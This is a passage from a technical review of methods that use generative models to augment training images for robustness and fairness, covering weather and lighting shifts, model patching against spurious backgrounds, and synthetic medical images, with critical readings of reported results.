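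As printed, the MRT algorithm searches less thoroughly than its description suggests. It draws a δ for every picture in a batch, repeats this to produce ten such batches, and keeps the one with the highest total loss. Within each batch, hard draws for some pictures mostly cancel out easy draws for others. With 64 pictures in a batch, choosing the worst batch raises the average loss above normal by only about an eighth as much as choosing the worst draw for each picture separately would. MRT should therefore behave much like training on a single random draw, and in the paper's direct comparisons its accuracy is always within three percentage points of MDA's.

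More searching did not reliably improve accuracy. On photographs of house numbers with altered brightness, raising k from 1 to 50 raised MRT's accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% but lowered MDA's from 81.7% to 79.7% and MAT's from 81.9% to 76.3%. With k = 10, MRT scored 82.6%, but another table in the paper gives 70.9% for what appears to be the same test, so differences of one or two points in these experiments mean little.

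### From light snow to a blizzard

Pictures of light snow are much easier to collect than pictures of a blizzard, so a method that learns from light snow and works in blizzards would be useful. Robey and colleagues tested this on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign pictures with simulated weather at severities from 0 (none) to 5. They trained G on unlabelled pictures of severities 0 and 2, trained the classifier with MRT on labelled pictures of severity 0, and tested the classifier at severities 3 to 5.

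They compared it with two classifiers that also had labelled pictures of severity 2. One used ordinary training, and the other used a method designed to withstand the worst small changes in pixel values. At severity 5, the accuracies were as follows:

| Condition | Ordinary training with severity-2 labels | Pixel-robust training with severity-2 labels | MRT without severity-2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
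| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

The advantage was smaller in milder conditions. In snow of severity 4, MRT scored 77.8%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training and 77.3% for pixel-robust training. At severity 3, it was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary training.

This is good evidence that a learned change can be useful beyond the severity at which the generator learned it, especially since the other classifiers had more labels. But the gain could come from greater variety rather than anything specific to snow, because MRT produces new versions of each sign throughout training, while the severity-2 collection is fixed. Adding ordinary programmed alterations to the severity-2 pictures would have been a useful control.

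The snow is also artificial. The same program generated it at every severity, and G learned that program's style at severity 2. A real blizzard has effects that a stronger setting of the program may not reproduce, such as covering a sign until nobody can read it.

### The ImageNet-C results

Robey and colleagues also ran tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, and ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet's test pictures. For each type of corruption, they trained G on ten classes and then used it to train a classifier on fifty others. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, which trains on pictures altered by random mixtures of programmed changes.

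| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

On snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix scored below 2%, the accuracy expected from guessing among fifty classes. A classifier that has learned anything should not do worse than guessing, especially on brighter pictures when it gets 29% right in fog. Robey and colleagues seem more likely to have made a mistake in training or testing AugMix than to have found a weakness in it, though they present the low scores as a weakness. Ordinary training is the fairer comparison on those three corruptions, and MDA beats it by 9 to 26 points.

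AugMix beat MDA on fog by 4.5 points, although MDA had the considerable advantage of a generator trained on the corruption used in the test. AugMix used only general-purpose alterations. The table therefore shows what engineers can gain when they know which corruption to expect and have unlabelled examples of it, but it provides little evidence about unexpected weather.

### Real changes in lighting

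Some of the lighting experiments used real variation. Robey and colleagues sorted photographs of German traffic signs by average brightness, trained G on unlabelled dark and bright ones, and trained classifiers on labelled dark ones. On bright signs, ordinary training scored 40.3%, MRT 50.4% and MAT 64.8%. On house numbers sorted the same way, ordinary training scored 30.5%, MRT 70.9% and MAT 52.2%. Generated lighting helped in both cases, but MAT did better than MRT on the signs and worse on the house numbers.

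These results are more convincing than the ones for snow because the photographs are real. But they make a weaker case for learned generators, since changes in brightness are easy to program. Multiplying every pixel by a random number might have worked as well, and the paper does not include that comparison.

Engineers can also apply a generator to a dataset it was not trained on. A generator that had learned to darken the German signs raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. Snow transferred less well. With MDA, a snow generator from ImageNet-C raised accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs from 52.0% to 62.2%. A generator trained on CURE-TSR's own snow raised it to 74.5%, more than twice the gain, even though both datasets are supposed to show the same weather.

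Robey and colleagues also used two generators in sequence, one trained for low contrast and one for fog. On pictures with both changes, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%, although neither the generators nor the classifier had trained on such pictures.

### Better generators and better classifiers

To test how much the generator's quality matters, Robey and colleagues trained a generator to turn low-contrast house numbers into high-contrast ones and saved copies of it at eight points, from 10 training steps to 4,000. They trained classifiers with each copy five times and found that accuracy rose with the generator's training. After 10 steps, the generator produced only noise, and the classifier did about as well as with ordinary training. The noise probably did no harm because half of the loss still came from the original pictures.

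This supports the common-sense view that better pictures make better training data. However, training the generator longer probably made it better at both producing realistic pictures and keeping the digits legible, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of realism. Realistic pictures can still have wrong labels, as with the swapped generator on Elm Street, which would make perfect snow but mislabel every picture.

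### Searching for difficult pictures

Random draws mostly produce whatever is common in the generator's own training data. If only one snowy picture in a thousand showed a blizzard, MDA would rarely give the classifier one. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used StyleGAN, a GAN that builds a picture from coarse and fine styles. In portraits, the coarse styles affect features such as pose, and the fine styles mainly affect colour.

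Their method, AdvMix, first finds the codes that reproduce a labelled picture. It keeps the coarse codes and searches by gradient for fine codes that make the classifier fail. A simpler version, RandMix, picks the fine codes at random. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue, varied the colours in StyleGAN's training data, and trained a simple linear classifier on the results:

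| StyleGAN's training digits | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Colours balanced | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

The search did slightly worse than random choice when the digits' colours were balanced. It did far better when almost all the digits were red, because it looked for the green and blue ones that random choice rarely produced. On real portraits, AdvMix raised smile-recognition accuracy from 90.2% to 92.3%, while RandMix raised it only to 90.4%.

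Searching for high losses is risky when the generator makes label errors, because the search tends to select them. Suppose 1% of the values of δ make G erase the pedestrian. A good detector will output "no" for the empty street, but the label is still "yes", so the loss is very high. MDA would use such a picture 1% of the time. A program that made ten draws for each picture and kept the one with the highest loss would usually choose an erased pedestrian whenever it drew one, which would happen almost 10% of the time. A gradient search could find them even more often. AdvMix also depends on the generator preserving labels, since Gowal and colleagues assume that the fine styles never affect the label. That is reasonable for smiles, but in a street scene the fine styles may determine whether a distant child appears.

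Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, searched for small changes to a GAN's internal signals that would make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. They had people check the resulting pictures and discarded those whose correct label had changed. They still found misleading changes for over 80% of the pictures with each of four classifiers. Human checking was practical because they were testing classifiers, which takes far fewer pictures than training them.

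In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues start from something closer to a written partial specification. The engineers list the attributes that may change, such as an object's size, material or position, but need no pictures from the conditions in which the classifier will work. A program then searches for new attribute values, moving the attributes and the classifier's internal response as far as it can from the original while trying to keep the classifier's answer correct. This should make the search less likely to find pictures with the wrong label. The paper describes the method as min-max training, although the search procedure it gives does not maximise the classifier's errors.

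Gokhale and colleagues tested the method on computer-drawn pictures of single objects, where the task was to name the object's colour. In the harder test, the training objects were all in the upper half of the picture and the test objects in the lower half. The method raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best method based on pixel changes. But when they gave more weight to exploring new attributes, the generator drew several objects of different colours in one picture, so a single colour label no longer made sense.

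They also trained a classifier using only blur and random noise and tested it on simulated fog, snow and frost. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.8%, and with blur alone it was 78.4%. Anyone who reports a gain from generated snow should therefore check how much of it blur alone would produce.

### Classes with few examples

A classifier may learn to ignore a change in common objects but not in rare ones. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues studied this with Kuzushiji-49, a collection of 49 types of handwritten Japanese character. They removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5, then altered each remaining picture once at random, for instance by rotating it. Rotation works the same way for every character, so a network could learn to ignore it from the common characters and then ignore it in the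 rare ones too.

The networks mostly failed to do so. The rarer the character, the more a network's output changed when Zhou and colleagues rotated a test picture. The same happened when every class had the same number of original characters and the rare classes differed only in having fewer rotated versions. Using the rare pictures more often in training helped a little, but repeating the same five rotated characters adds no new angles.

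To address this, they trained MUNIT on the whole collection without class labels, so that it learned the variation from the common classes, and then used it to alter pictures of the rare ones. On German traffic signs, with between 5 and 1,907 training pictures per class, this raised average accuracy across the classes from 77.3% to 81.4% when combined with the best existing method for classes of unequal size, and from 64.5% to 75.2% with a simpler method. The simpler method reached only 66.2% when they altered pictures from every class instead of just those with fewer than 25 examples. The common classes already had plenty of real variety, and the lower-quality generated pictures hindered training.

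The benefit also depended on the dataset. On iNaturalist, which covers 8,142 species, the generator did not help. Zhou and colleagues suggest it could not model so much variety while preserving the differences between species. On two datasets of small everyday images, RandAugment, which applies random programmed alterations, beat the generator in four of six comparisons.

A pedestrian detector could easily have this problem. It might learn to ignore snow from thousands of pictures of standing adults and still fail to recognise a wheelchair user in a snowstorm. The experiments don't test this directly, because wheelchair users and standing adults share the label "pedestrian", and Zhou and colleagues leave differences within a label to future research. But adding snow to every available picture of a wheelchair user would be an easy precaution, as long as somebody checks that the generator doesn't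 remove the wheelchair.

### Conditions that nobody modelled

A generator can only imitate conditions it has learned, but a car will also encounter unfamiliar ones. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give the broadest comparison of methods for handling such unfamiliar conditions. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. One method used CycleGAN to change a nuisance variable, such as an object's colour, while keeping the label.

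CycleGAN was consistently the best method when the nuisance variable was a spurious cue, as in the example of shape and background. When some values of the nuisance variable were rare or missing in training, CycleGAN still helped, but usually less than pretraining the network on a large general dataset. When values are missing, the generator has no examples of them either, so it can at most make the classifier less sensitive to the kind of variation present in the training data.

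No method worked best on every data set. On tissue slides from several hospitals, pretraining did not help and random colour changes made results worse, although such changes were essential on two data sets of simple rendered objects. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the choice of network mattered more than the training method. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from a data set alone which method will work best.

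*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared seven pretrained networks and five training methods on five datasets. Ordinary training with augmentation was very hard to beat, as long as the pretrained network suited the task. Robey and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers. A large pretrained network might start with higher accuracy in snow and gain less from the generator.

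Learning from several known conditions can partly make up for missing ones. A follow-up in Robey's 2024 thesis trains generators on the differences among several sources, such as hospitals that stain their slides differently, and then tests classifiers on sources that were not in the training data. This makes sense if a new source differs from the old ones in the way they differ from each other, which is doubtful for a once-in-a-century snowfall.

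### Generated weather and real roads

Recent driving studies have tested generated weather against real weather. One of them, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), used no real bad-weather pictures in training. A simulator renders each scene in both clear and bad weather, which avoids the ambiguity of unpaired collections. These matched pairs, together with a diffusion model, help train a GAN that adds bad weather to real, labelled photographs.

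The researchers then trained a network to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, using clear photographs from ACDC and the generated versions. It scored 78.6% mean intersection over union on ACDC's real bad-weather pictures. This measure divides the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the result over the classes. The score was higher than the same pretrained network achieved without the generated pictures, and close to those of the best existing methods. The clear pictures and the test pictures come from the same collection, so the test covered new weather but probably not an unfamiliar camera or style of street.

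Generated weather can also help when engineers already have a lot of real data. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) added generated video, including rain, fog and night scenes, to sets of 2,000 to 20,000 real clips and trained a network to locate lane markings in 3D. The generated video improved results over real clips alone, most of all in extreme weather. It also helped considerably where Albumentations, a standard library of programmed alterations, did little.

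That last comparison is important, given how well blur worked for Gokhale and colleagues. If a filter did as well as a generator, engineers would have little reason to accept the generator's label errors. *FrozenDrive* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a complete driving model, between its own generated rain and night scenes, hand-made filters, and two other generators. It tests them on real drives in rain and at night, and measures route planning as well as object detection.

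*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that studies of earlier driving generators misjudged the value of the generated data and that redrawing existing scenes with the same layout did not improve perception. Inserting new 3D objects did improve it, with less than 2% extra data. Distant objects generally helped, while nearby ones could block too much of the view.

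Adding snow to a scene also keeps its layout, so this result seems to conflict with the previous ones. A new appearance probably helps only when the original data lack it. A foggy version of a street may add a great deal to a collection full of sunny streets, where another sunny version would add little. Inserting objects could also put a person lying in the road into a data set that has none, which no weather edit can do.

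Keeping the labels correct is still difficult. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a text-guided editor to add rain, fog, night and snow to clear daytime pictures from BDD100K. The editor sometimes hallucinated, and the researchers had to correct the results. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoAWG* that existing generators face a trade-off between convincing weather and labels that engineers can reuse. Their generator, developed at the electronics and car company Xiaomi, constrains some parts of the scene more than others, so the weather can change a lot while pedestrians and other safety-critical objects change little.

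*RealWeather* (2026) starts with real video of bad weather, generates a clear version of it, and trains a model to turn the clear version back into the real one. The model therefore learns to produce weather from real examples. The generator's mistakes affect only the input, but they can still do damage. If the generated clear version omits a child who is visible in the real snow, the pair trains the model to add a child along with the snow. Adding a child to a street labelled as empty would be the more dangerous kind of label error.

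## Removing reliance on misleading backgrounds and markings

Unlike missing weather, misleading backgrounds and markings are common in the training pictures, but each appears mostly with one label. The partial specification is that a named feature must not affect the label. For example, a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, and a skin cancer beside a coloured bandage is still a cancer.

Researchers often study reliance on backgrounds with Waterbirds, a data set made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right but every picture in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

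ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, has a similar but unintended problem. About half of its benign pictures show a coloured bandage, and none of its malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means no cancer.

### How model patching works

In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) proposed training a classifier on generated versions of each picture in which only the misleading feature has changed. Every training picture needs a class label, such as "landbird", and a subgroup label, such as "water". Their implementation, CAMEL, has two stages.

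In the first stage, engineers train a separate CycleGAN for each class. One learns to change the background of landbird images from land to water and back, using unpaired images of landbirds on land and on water, and another does the same for waterbirds. Training on one class at a time discourages the generators from turning landbirds into waterbirds. Data can be very scarce at this stage, since there are only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

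In the second stage, the program uses these generators to produce a version of each training picture for every subgroup in its class. A landbird gets one version on land and one on water. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifier's predicted probabilities for the two versions, and m their average. The main consistency loss is:

L_s = ½ [KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 on land and 0.3 on water, then m is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.21. A second term, L_t = KL(p‖m), keeps the prediction p for the original picture close to the average for the generated ones, which should make the classifier less likely to rely on traces left by the generators.

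The full objective adds these terms to a loss on the labelled pictures:

L = L_group + (λ/2) E[L_s + L_t]

To compute L_group, the program finds the subgroup with the highest average loss in each class, then averages these losses over the classes. The 56 waterbirds on land can therefore affect L_group as much as the 1,057 on water.

### What the theorem proves

Goel and colleagues assume that every picture belongs to a coupled set, which contains one picture from each subgroup of its class. The pictures in a set share all the features that matter for the class, differ only in subgroup features, and are equally likely. For example, the set for a gull on a beach would also contain the same gull at sea. Most of these counterparts are missing from the training data, so the CycleGAN generates substitutes.

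The assumption fits Waterbirds, because its makers could paste any bird onto any background. It is less certain for skin lesions. If doctors mostly put bandages beside large moles, a small mole with a bandage is less likely than the same mole without one, so the two can't form a coupled set.

The theorem concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction, Z the subgroup and [X] the coupled set. If the classifier ignores the background, then Ŷ reveals nothing about Z once [X] is known, and the mutual information is zero. With two subgroups, it can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The theorem gives this bound:

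I(Ŷ; Z | [X]) ≤ E[(√L_s + √L₁ + √L₂)²]

L₁ and L₂ measure how much the generated pictures in each subgroup differ from the true counterparts.

The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the two true pictures in a coupled set. L_s is the same divergence for the two generated pictures. The square root of this divergence behaves like a distance, so the distance between the predictions for the true pictures can't exceed the length of the path through the predictions for the generated ones. That path has three parts, which correspond to the three terms in the bound. L₁ and L₂ appear because a classifier's predictions for two pictures can't differ more, by this measure, than the pictures themselves, and the loss of an ideal discriminator measures how much the pictures differ.

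The bound therefore depends on how well engineers train the generator. If L_s is zero and L₁ and L₂ are both 0.04, the mutual information is at most 0.16. If L₁ and L₂ are both above about 0.17, the bound exceeds 0.69 and guarantees nothing, even though the classifier treats every pair of generated pictures identically.

The theorem requires a discriminator that compares each generated picture with its true counterpart. Goel and colleagues instead used the original CycleGAN, whose discriminators evaluate one picture at a time and could not have detected the swap on Elm Street. Its training losses therefore do not measure L₁ and L₂, so the theorem does not certify any of the classifiers they trained.

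### Results on birds and skin lesions

On Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues compared patching with ordinary training and with group-robust training, which minimises the loss on the worst of the four groups without generating any pictures. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
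| Ordinary | 98.9% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| Group-robust | 94.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 92.4% | 83.8% |
| Patched | 90.8% | 90.4% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

The patched classifier's last figure is below all four of its group averages because the worst group varied from run to run. Compared with ordinary training, patching raised accuracy on the two rare groups by 15 and 17 percentage points and lowered it on the two common groups by 8 and 5. One would expect these changes if the classifier had stopped using the background, which had helped it on the common groups.

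Patching had a smaller advantage over group-robust training on a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people were women. Worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 82.2% with group-robust training and 83.9% with patching.

For skin lesions, Goel and colleagues could train a CycleGAN only on the benign class, since no malignant picture had a bandage. Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 65.0% with group-robust training and 77.5% with patching. Patching raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 65.6% to 78.9%. An appendix gives the same worst-group figures as results for the validation set. Goel and colleagues also used that set to choose the training settings, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The set has 204 malignant pictures, so the patched classifier caught about 27 more cancers than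 the ordinary one.

However, patching did not improve AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant picture a higher cancer score than a random benign one. AUROC was 92.5% with either ordinary training or patching, and 89.5% with group-robust training. The patched classifier may have caught more cancers partly by calling more lesions malignant, which engineers could also achieve by lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold. But bandages do predict the label in this validation set, so a classifier that ignored them would need to separate malignant from benign lesions better by their appearance to keep the same AUROC. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

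Malignant pictures with bandages would provide a better test. Goel and colleagues made some by cutting bandages out of benign pictures and pasting them onto malignant ones. Heat maps of these pictures showed that the ordinary classifier relied on the bandage, while the patched one relied on the lesion. However, they do not report the patched classifier's accuracy on these pictures.

### How much the generated pictures contributed

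Goel and colleagues also replaced the CycleGAN's pictures with alternatives and varied λ, the weight of the consistency loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the largest accuracy gap between two subgroups of the same class in brackets:

| Pictures that should get the same prediction | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched real pictures from different subgroups | 74.2% (19.5) | 71.9% (23.4) | 74.2% (23.1) |
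| Programmed alterations | 87.5% (7.0) | 88.5% (6.5) | 79.2% (37.5) |
| CycleGAN pictures | 82.0% (12.5) | 83.3% (10.8) | 89.1% (3.1) |
| CycleGAN pictures with programmed alterations | 89.1% (0.2) | 90.6% (1.3) | 53.5% (19.4) |

The programmed alterations included rotations, colour changes and cutting out patches, and none was designed to change the background. At their best setting, they still reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy. The CycleGAN's learned transformation did only slightly better, at 89.1%, but it halved the gap between subgroups. Using both worked best, as long as λ was not too large.

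Adding the CycleGAN's pictures to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 72.7% to 76.9%. Most of the improvement from patching therefore depended on how the classifier was penalised, and adding generated pictures to a training set is unlikely to produce a similar gain on its own.

*RealPatch* (Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, 2022) looks for a real counterpart to each picture instead of generating one, with a matching technique that medical researchers use to compare treated and untreated patients. A pretrained network turns each picture into a list of features, and a simple statistical model uses these to estimate how likely the picture is to have, say, a water background. This estimate is called the propensity score. Pictures with extreme scores have no fair counterpart, so the program can leave them out. It pairs each remaining picture with the most similar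 one that has the opposite background, sometimes also requiring the two propensity scores to be close. The classifier then trains with almost the same objective as in CAMEL, but the consistency loss compares real pictures.

On Waterbirds, RealPatch reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 83.1% for the same group objective without matched pairs. The standard deviations over three runs were 2.5 and 3.7 points, so the matching may not have helped. When Romiti and colleagues ran CAMEL, it averaged 76.8% with a standard deviation of 18 points, whereas Goel and colleagues had reported a standard deviation of 0.4 points. At least one of the three new runs must have scored below 67%, about the level of ordinary training in the same experiments. CycleGANs are hard to train reliably, and Goel and colleagues had picked the generator for the celebrity faces by looking at samples because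 its training was unstable.

RealPatch avoids generator errors, but it can make bad matches. The paired celebrities usually had similar poses and expressions but did not always have the same hair colour, which was the label. When the hair colours differ, the consistency loss pushes the classifier to make the same prediction for a blond person and a dark-haired one. Matching also can't supply a picture that nobody has taken, such as one of a malignant lesion with a bandage.

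### Changing the bird and keeping the background

Diffusion models made another approach practical. A program can replace a landbird with a waterbird, leave the land behind it untouched, and change the label, rather than move the landbird to water and keep its label. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) developed such a method, diffusion-driven balancing (DDB), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*.

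DDB starts with an ordinarily trained classifier and selects the pictures on which that classifier has the lowest loss. These are mostly typical cases, such as landbirds on land. A segmentation model outlines the bird, and Stable Diffusion fills in the outline with a bird of the other class. DDB first learns an artificial word for each class from a few dozen example pictures, to help Stable Diffusion draw the right kind of bird. The background outside the outline should stay the same, so the edit can't replace one misleading background with another.

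The program then discards pictures whose edits seem to have failed. It drops a picture if the original classifier still gives the old class at least that class's average probability, or if the redrawn area contributes too little to the new class's score. Without this filter, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 85.8% to 81.7% on celebrity faces. In a collection of cats and dogs, the filter removed 75% of the dog pictures the program had tried to turn into cat pictures, often because the dog was too small to redraw properly or was not in the picture.

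Using the original classifier to filter the generated pictures is risky because its biases are what need correcting. If it relies heavily on backgrounds, it will still classify a well-drawn duck on a lawn as a landbird, and the filter will discard one of the most useful pictures. The accuracy figures suggest that the filter does more good than harm overall, but it could work worst for the most biased classifiers.

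DDB scored 93.0% on Waterbirds, against 74.6% for ordinary training. But a much simpler method, which retrains only the last layer of the classifier on a balanced set of real pictures, reached 92.9%. The simpler method did better on celebrity faces, with 88.3% against DDB's 85.8%, while DDB was clearly ahead on the cats and dogs, with 81.2% against 72.8%. Small differences mean little here, since DDB's score on Waterbirds varied between 89.9% and 93% depending on how many pictures (10, 20, 30 or 40) it used to learn its artificial words.

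These figures also can't be compared directly with those for CAMEL, because Goel and colleagues used uncropped Waterbirds images. The usual procedure crops the edges, which removes some of the misleading background.

### Medical images for under-represented patients

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to add images of patients who are rare in the training data. They trained the models on labelled and, where available, unlabelled images. The trained models can generate an image for a chosen diagnosis and a chosen property, such as the patient's sex or the hospital. The researchers requested each value of the property equally often, kept each disease as common as before, and added the generated images to the real training images.

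Unlike patching, this does not require the classifier to give matching predictions for a man and a woman. That is sensible because sex can affect how a disease looks or how likely it is, while a bandage has no effect on a mole.

Ktena and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin conditions, with at most 100 pictures of the under-represented sex. With generated pictures added, the classifier detected 27% more high-risk conditions than the baseline on patients similar to those in the training set, and 63% more on an Australian data set. The generated pictures also greatly reduced the difference between the sexes in the Australian data. However, the diffusion model had trained on unlabelled pictures from the Australian population, which the classifier had not seen.

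The chest X-ray experiment was stricter, because the generator had no images from the outside data set used for testing. On that data set, the average AUROC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes fell by 45%. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over a classifier with no augmentation, but by only 3.2% over one trained with the colour changes alone. As with blur and generated snow, most of the benefit came from a method that takes a few lines of code, in this case the random colour changes.

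Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, extended this approach with RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from a written report and a patient's age, sex, and race or ethnicity. They prompted it with each report for both sexes and for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. Three classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race. The program regenerated images that failed and discarded those that kept failing, which left 565,154 images.

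The checks show that a generator can perform poorly for the patients it is supposed to help. The real training set had only 2,452 images of Asian patients, the fewest of any group. The program discarded about 37% of the requests for Asian patients but less than 1% of those for each other group, so the generated set was less balanced than planned. It still had 40 times as many images of Asian patients as the real set.

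Moroianu and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. Compared with training on real images alone, mixing real and generated images raised AUROC by an average of 2.7% over five test collections, while training first on generated images and then on real ones raised it by 6.5%. A plausible reason is that finishing with real images corrects some of what the classifier learned from the generator's mistakes.

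Fairness mostly improved. The gap between the best and worst subgroups in how often sick patients were predicted to be healthy shrank by 19% on average. The gap in AUROC between groups defined by sex and age fell from 0.114 to 0.085 on one collection but rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on another. For groups defined by sex and race, it stayed at 0.149 on images from the hospital that had supplied the training data. Moroianu and colleagues did not compare the balanced set with an equally large unbalanced one, so some of the improvement may come from having more images. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* also reports smaller gaps with generated images, including differences in AUROC between racial groups of about 0.014, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for classifiers trained on real data.

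Ktena and colleagues warn that a biased generator can make inequality worse. It may produce only a narrow range of images for a rare group, or show the wrong disease. They recommend testing on real patients and continuing to collect real data, because people without medical training can miss such errors when the images look realistic.

### Generated pictures or more real ones

Instead of generating pictures, engineers could search the real ones the generator was trained on. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. For five classification tasks, they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned pictures on which Stable Diffusion was trained. They then further trained CLIP, a pretrained image classifier, on each set.

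CLIP started at 64.9% on a test of recognising aircraft models. It reached 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. It took about 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 real ones, and adding generated pictures to the full retrieved set made the results worse. Retrieved pictures did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks.

Geng and colleagues found that many generated images of aircraft showed the wrong engines or wheels, details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. To separate the effect of these errors from that of the faint traces the generator leaves in images, they used Stable Diffusion to edit real photographs to different degrees. Even slight editing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but moderately edited photographs were still much better for training than images generated from scratch, because they kept the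 right engines. This favours methods like CAMEL and DDB, which alter a real picture but keep most of it.

Newer generators do not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on pictures from thirteen open-source generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs from 200 classes. When the prompts contained only class names, the newer generators made more attractive pictures but worse training data, because their pictures covered less of the variety in real photographs and had less realistic textures. Detailed captions helped, but the researchers wrote them from real training pictures, which engineers may not have. These results do not conflict with the experiment by Robey and colleagues, in which a better-trained generator gave better classifiers, because that experiment compared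 training stages of a single generator.

Other results are more favourable to generated pictures. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) selected which pictures to generate, and its classifiers beat ones trained on real photographs by up to 15% on sketches and other unusual renderings of everyday objects. *SynGallery* (2026) used catalogue photographs of paintings to render how the paintings would look from different positions in a gallery. Training on 12,403 rendered views gave a recognition score of 73.5, compared with 67.2 for the same number of original photographs. The partial specification here is that a painting's identity doesn't change with the viewer's position. Catalogue photographs don't show that variation in viewpoint.

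Retrieval works best for things people often photograph. Engineers could probably find plenty of ducks on lawns, but they may find few malignant lesions with bandages, and hospitals can't always share the images they have. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that are missing from the original collection, but they did not test whether generated pictures make classifiers fairer or less dependent on misleading cues.

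Whichever pictures engineers train on, they need real ones for testing, because good results on generated pictures don't guarantee good results on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrated this with generated versions of 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. In a deliberately artificial experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. It did badly on real pictures, but a test on generated pictures alone would not have revealed the problem.

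### Finding a cue that nobody has named

CAMEL and RealPatch both need somebody to name the misleading cue and record whether each training picture contains it. Five cues, each present or absent, divide a class into 32 subgroups, and connecting every pair would take 496 CycleGANs. A generator that handles many subgroups at once would avoid training so many models, but some of the subgroups might still contain no pictures. Ktena and colleagues point out that hospitals often don't record sensitive attributes, partly to protect patients' privacy, and that the standard scale for skin tone is less accurate for darker skin.

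Other methods try to find the cue automatically, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare several of them. JTT trains a classifier briefly, then gives more weight to the pictures it got wrong. If the classifier has learned to follow the background, these will include many of the waterbirds on land. MaskTune covers the part of each picture that a trained classifier relied on most, then trains the classifier again so that it has to use something else. DISC checks the pictures against a prepared list of concepts, so somebody must have thought to include the relevant concept.

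Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 86.7% with JTT, 86.4% with MaskTune and 88.7% with DISC. MaskTune and DISC used no subgroup labels. JTT and DDB don't need them for the training pictures but use them on validation pictures to choose their settings, so someone still has to identify the misleading cue.

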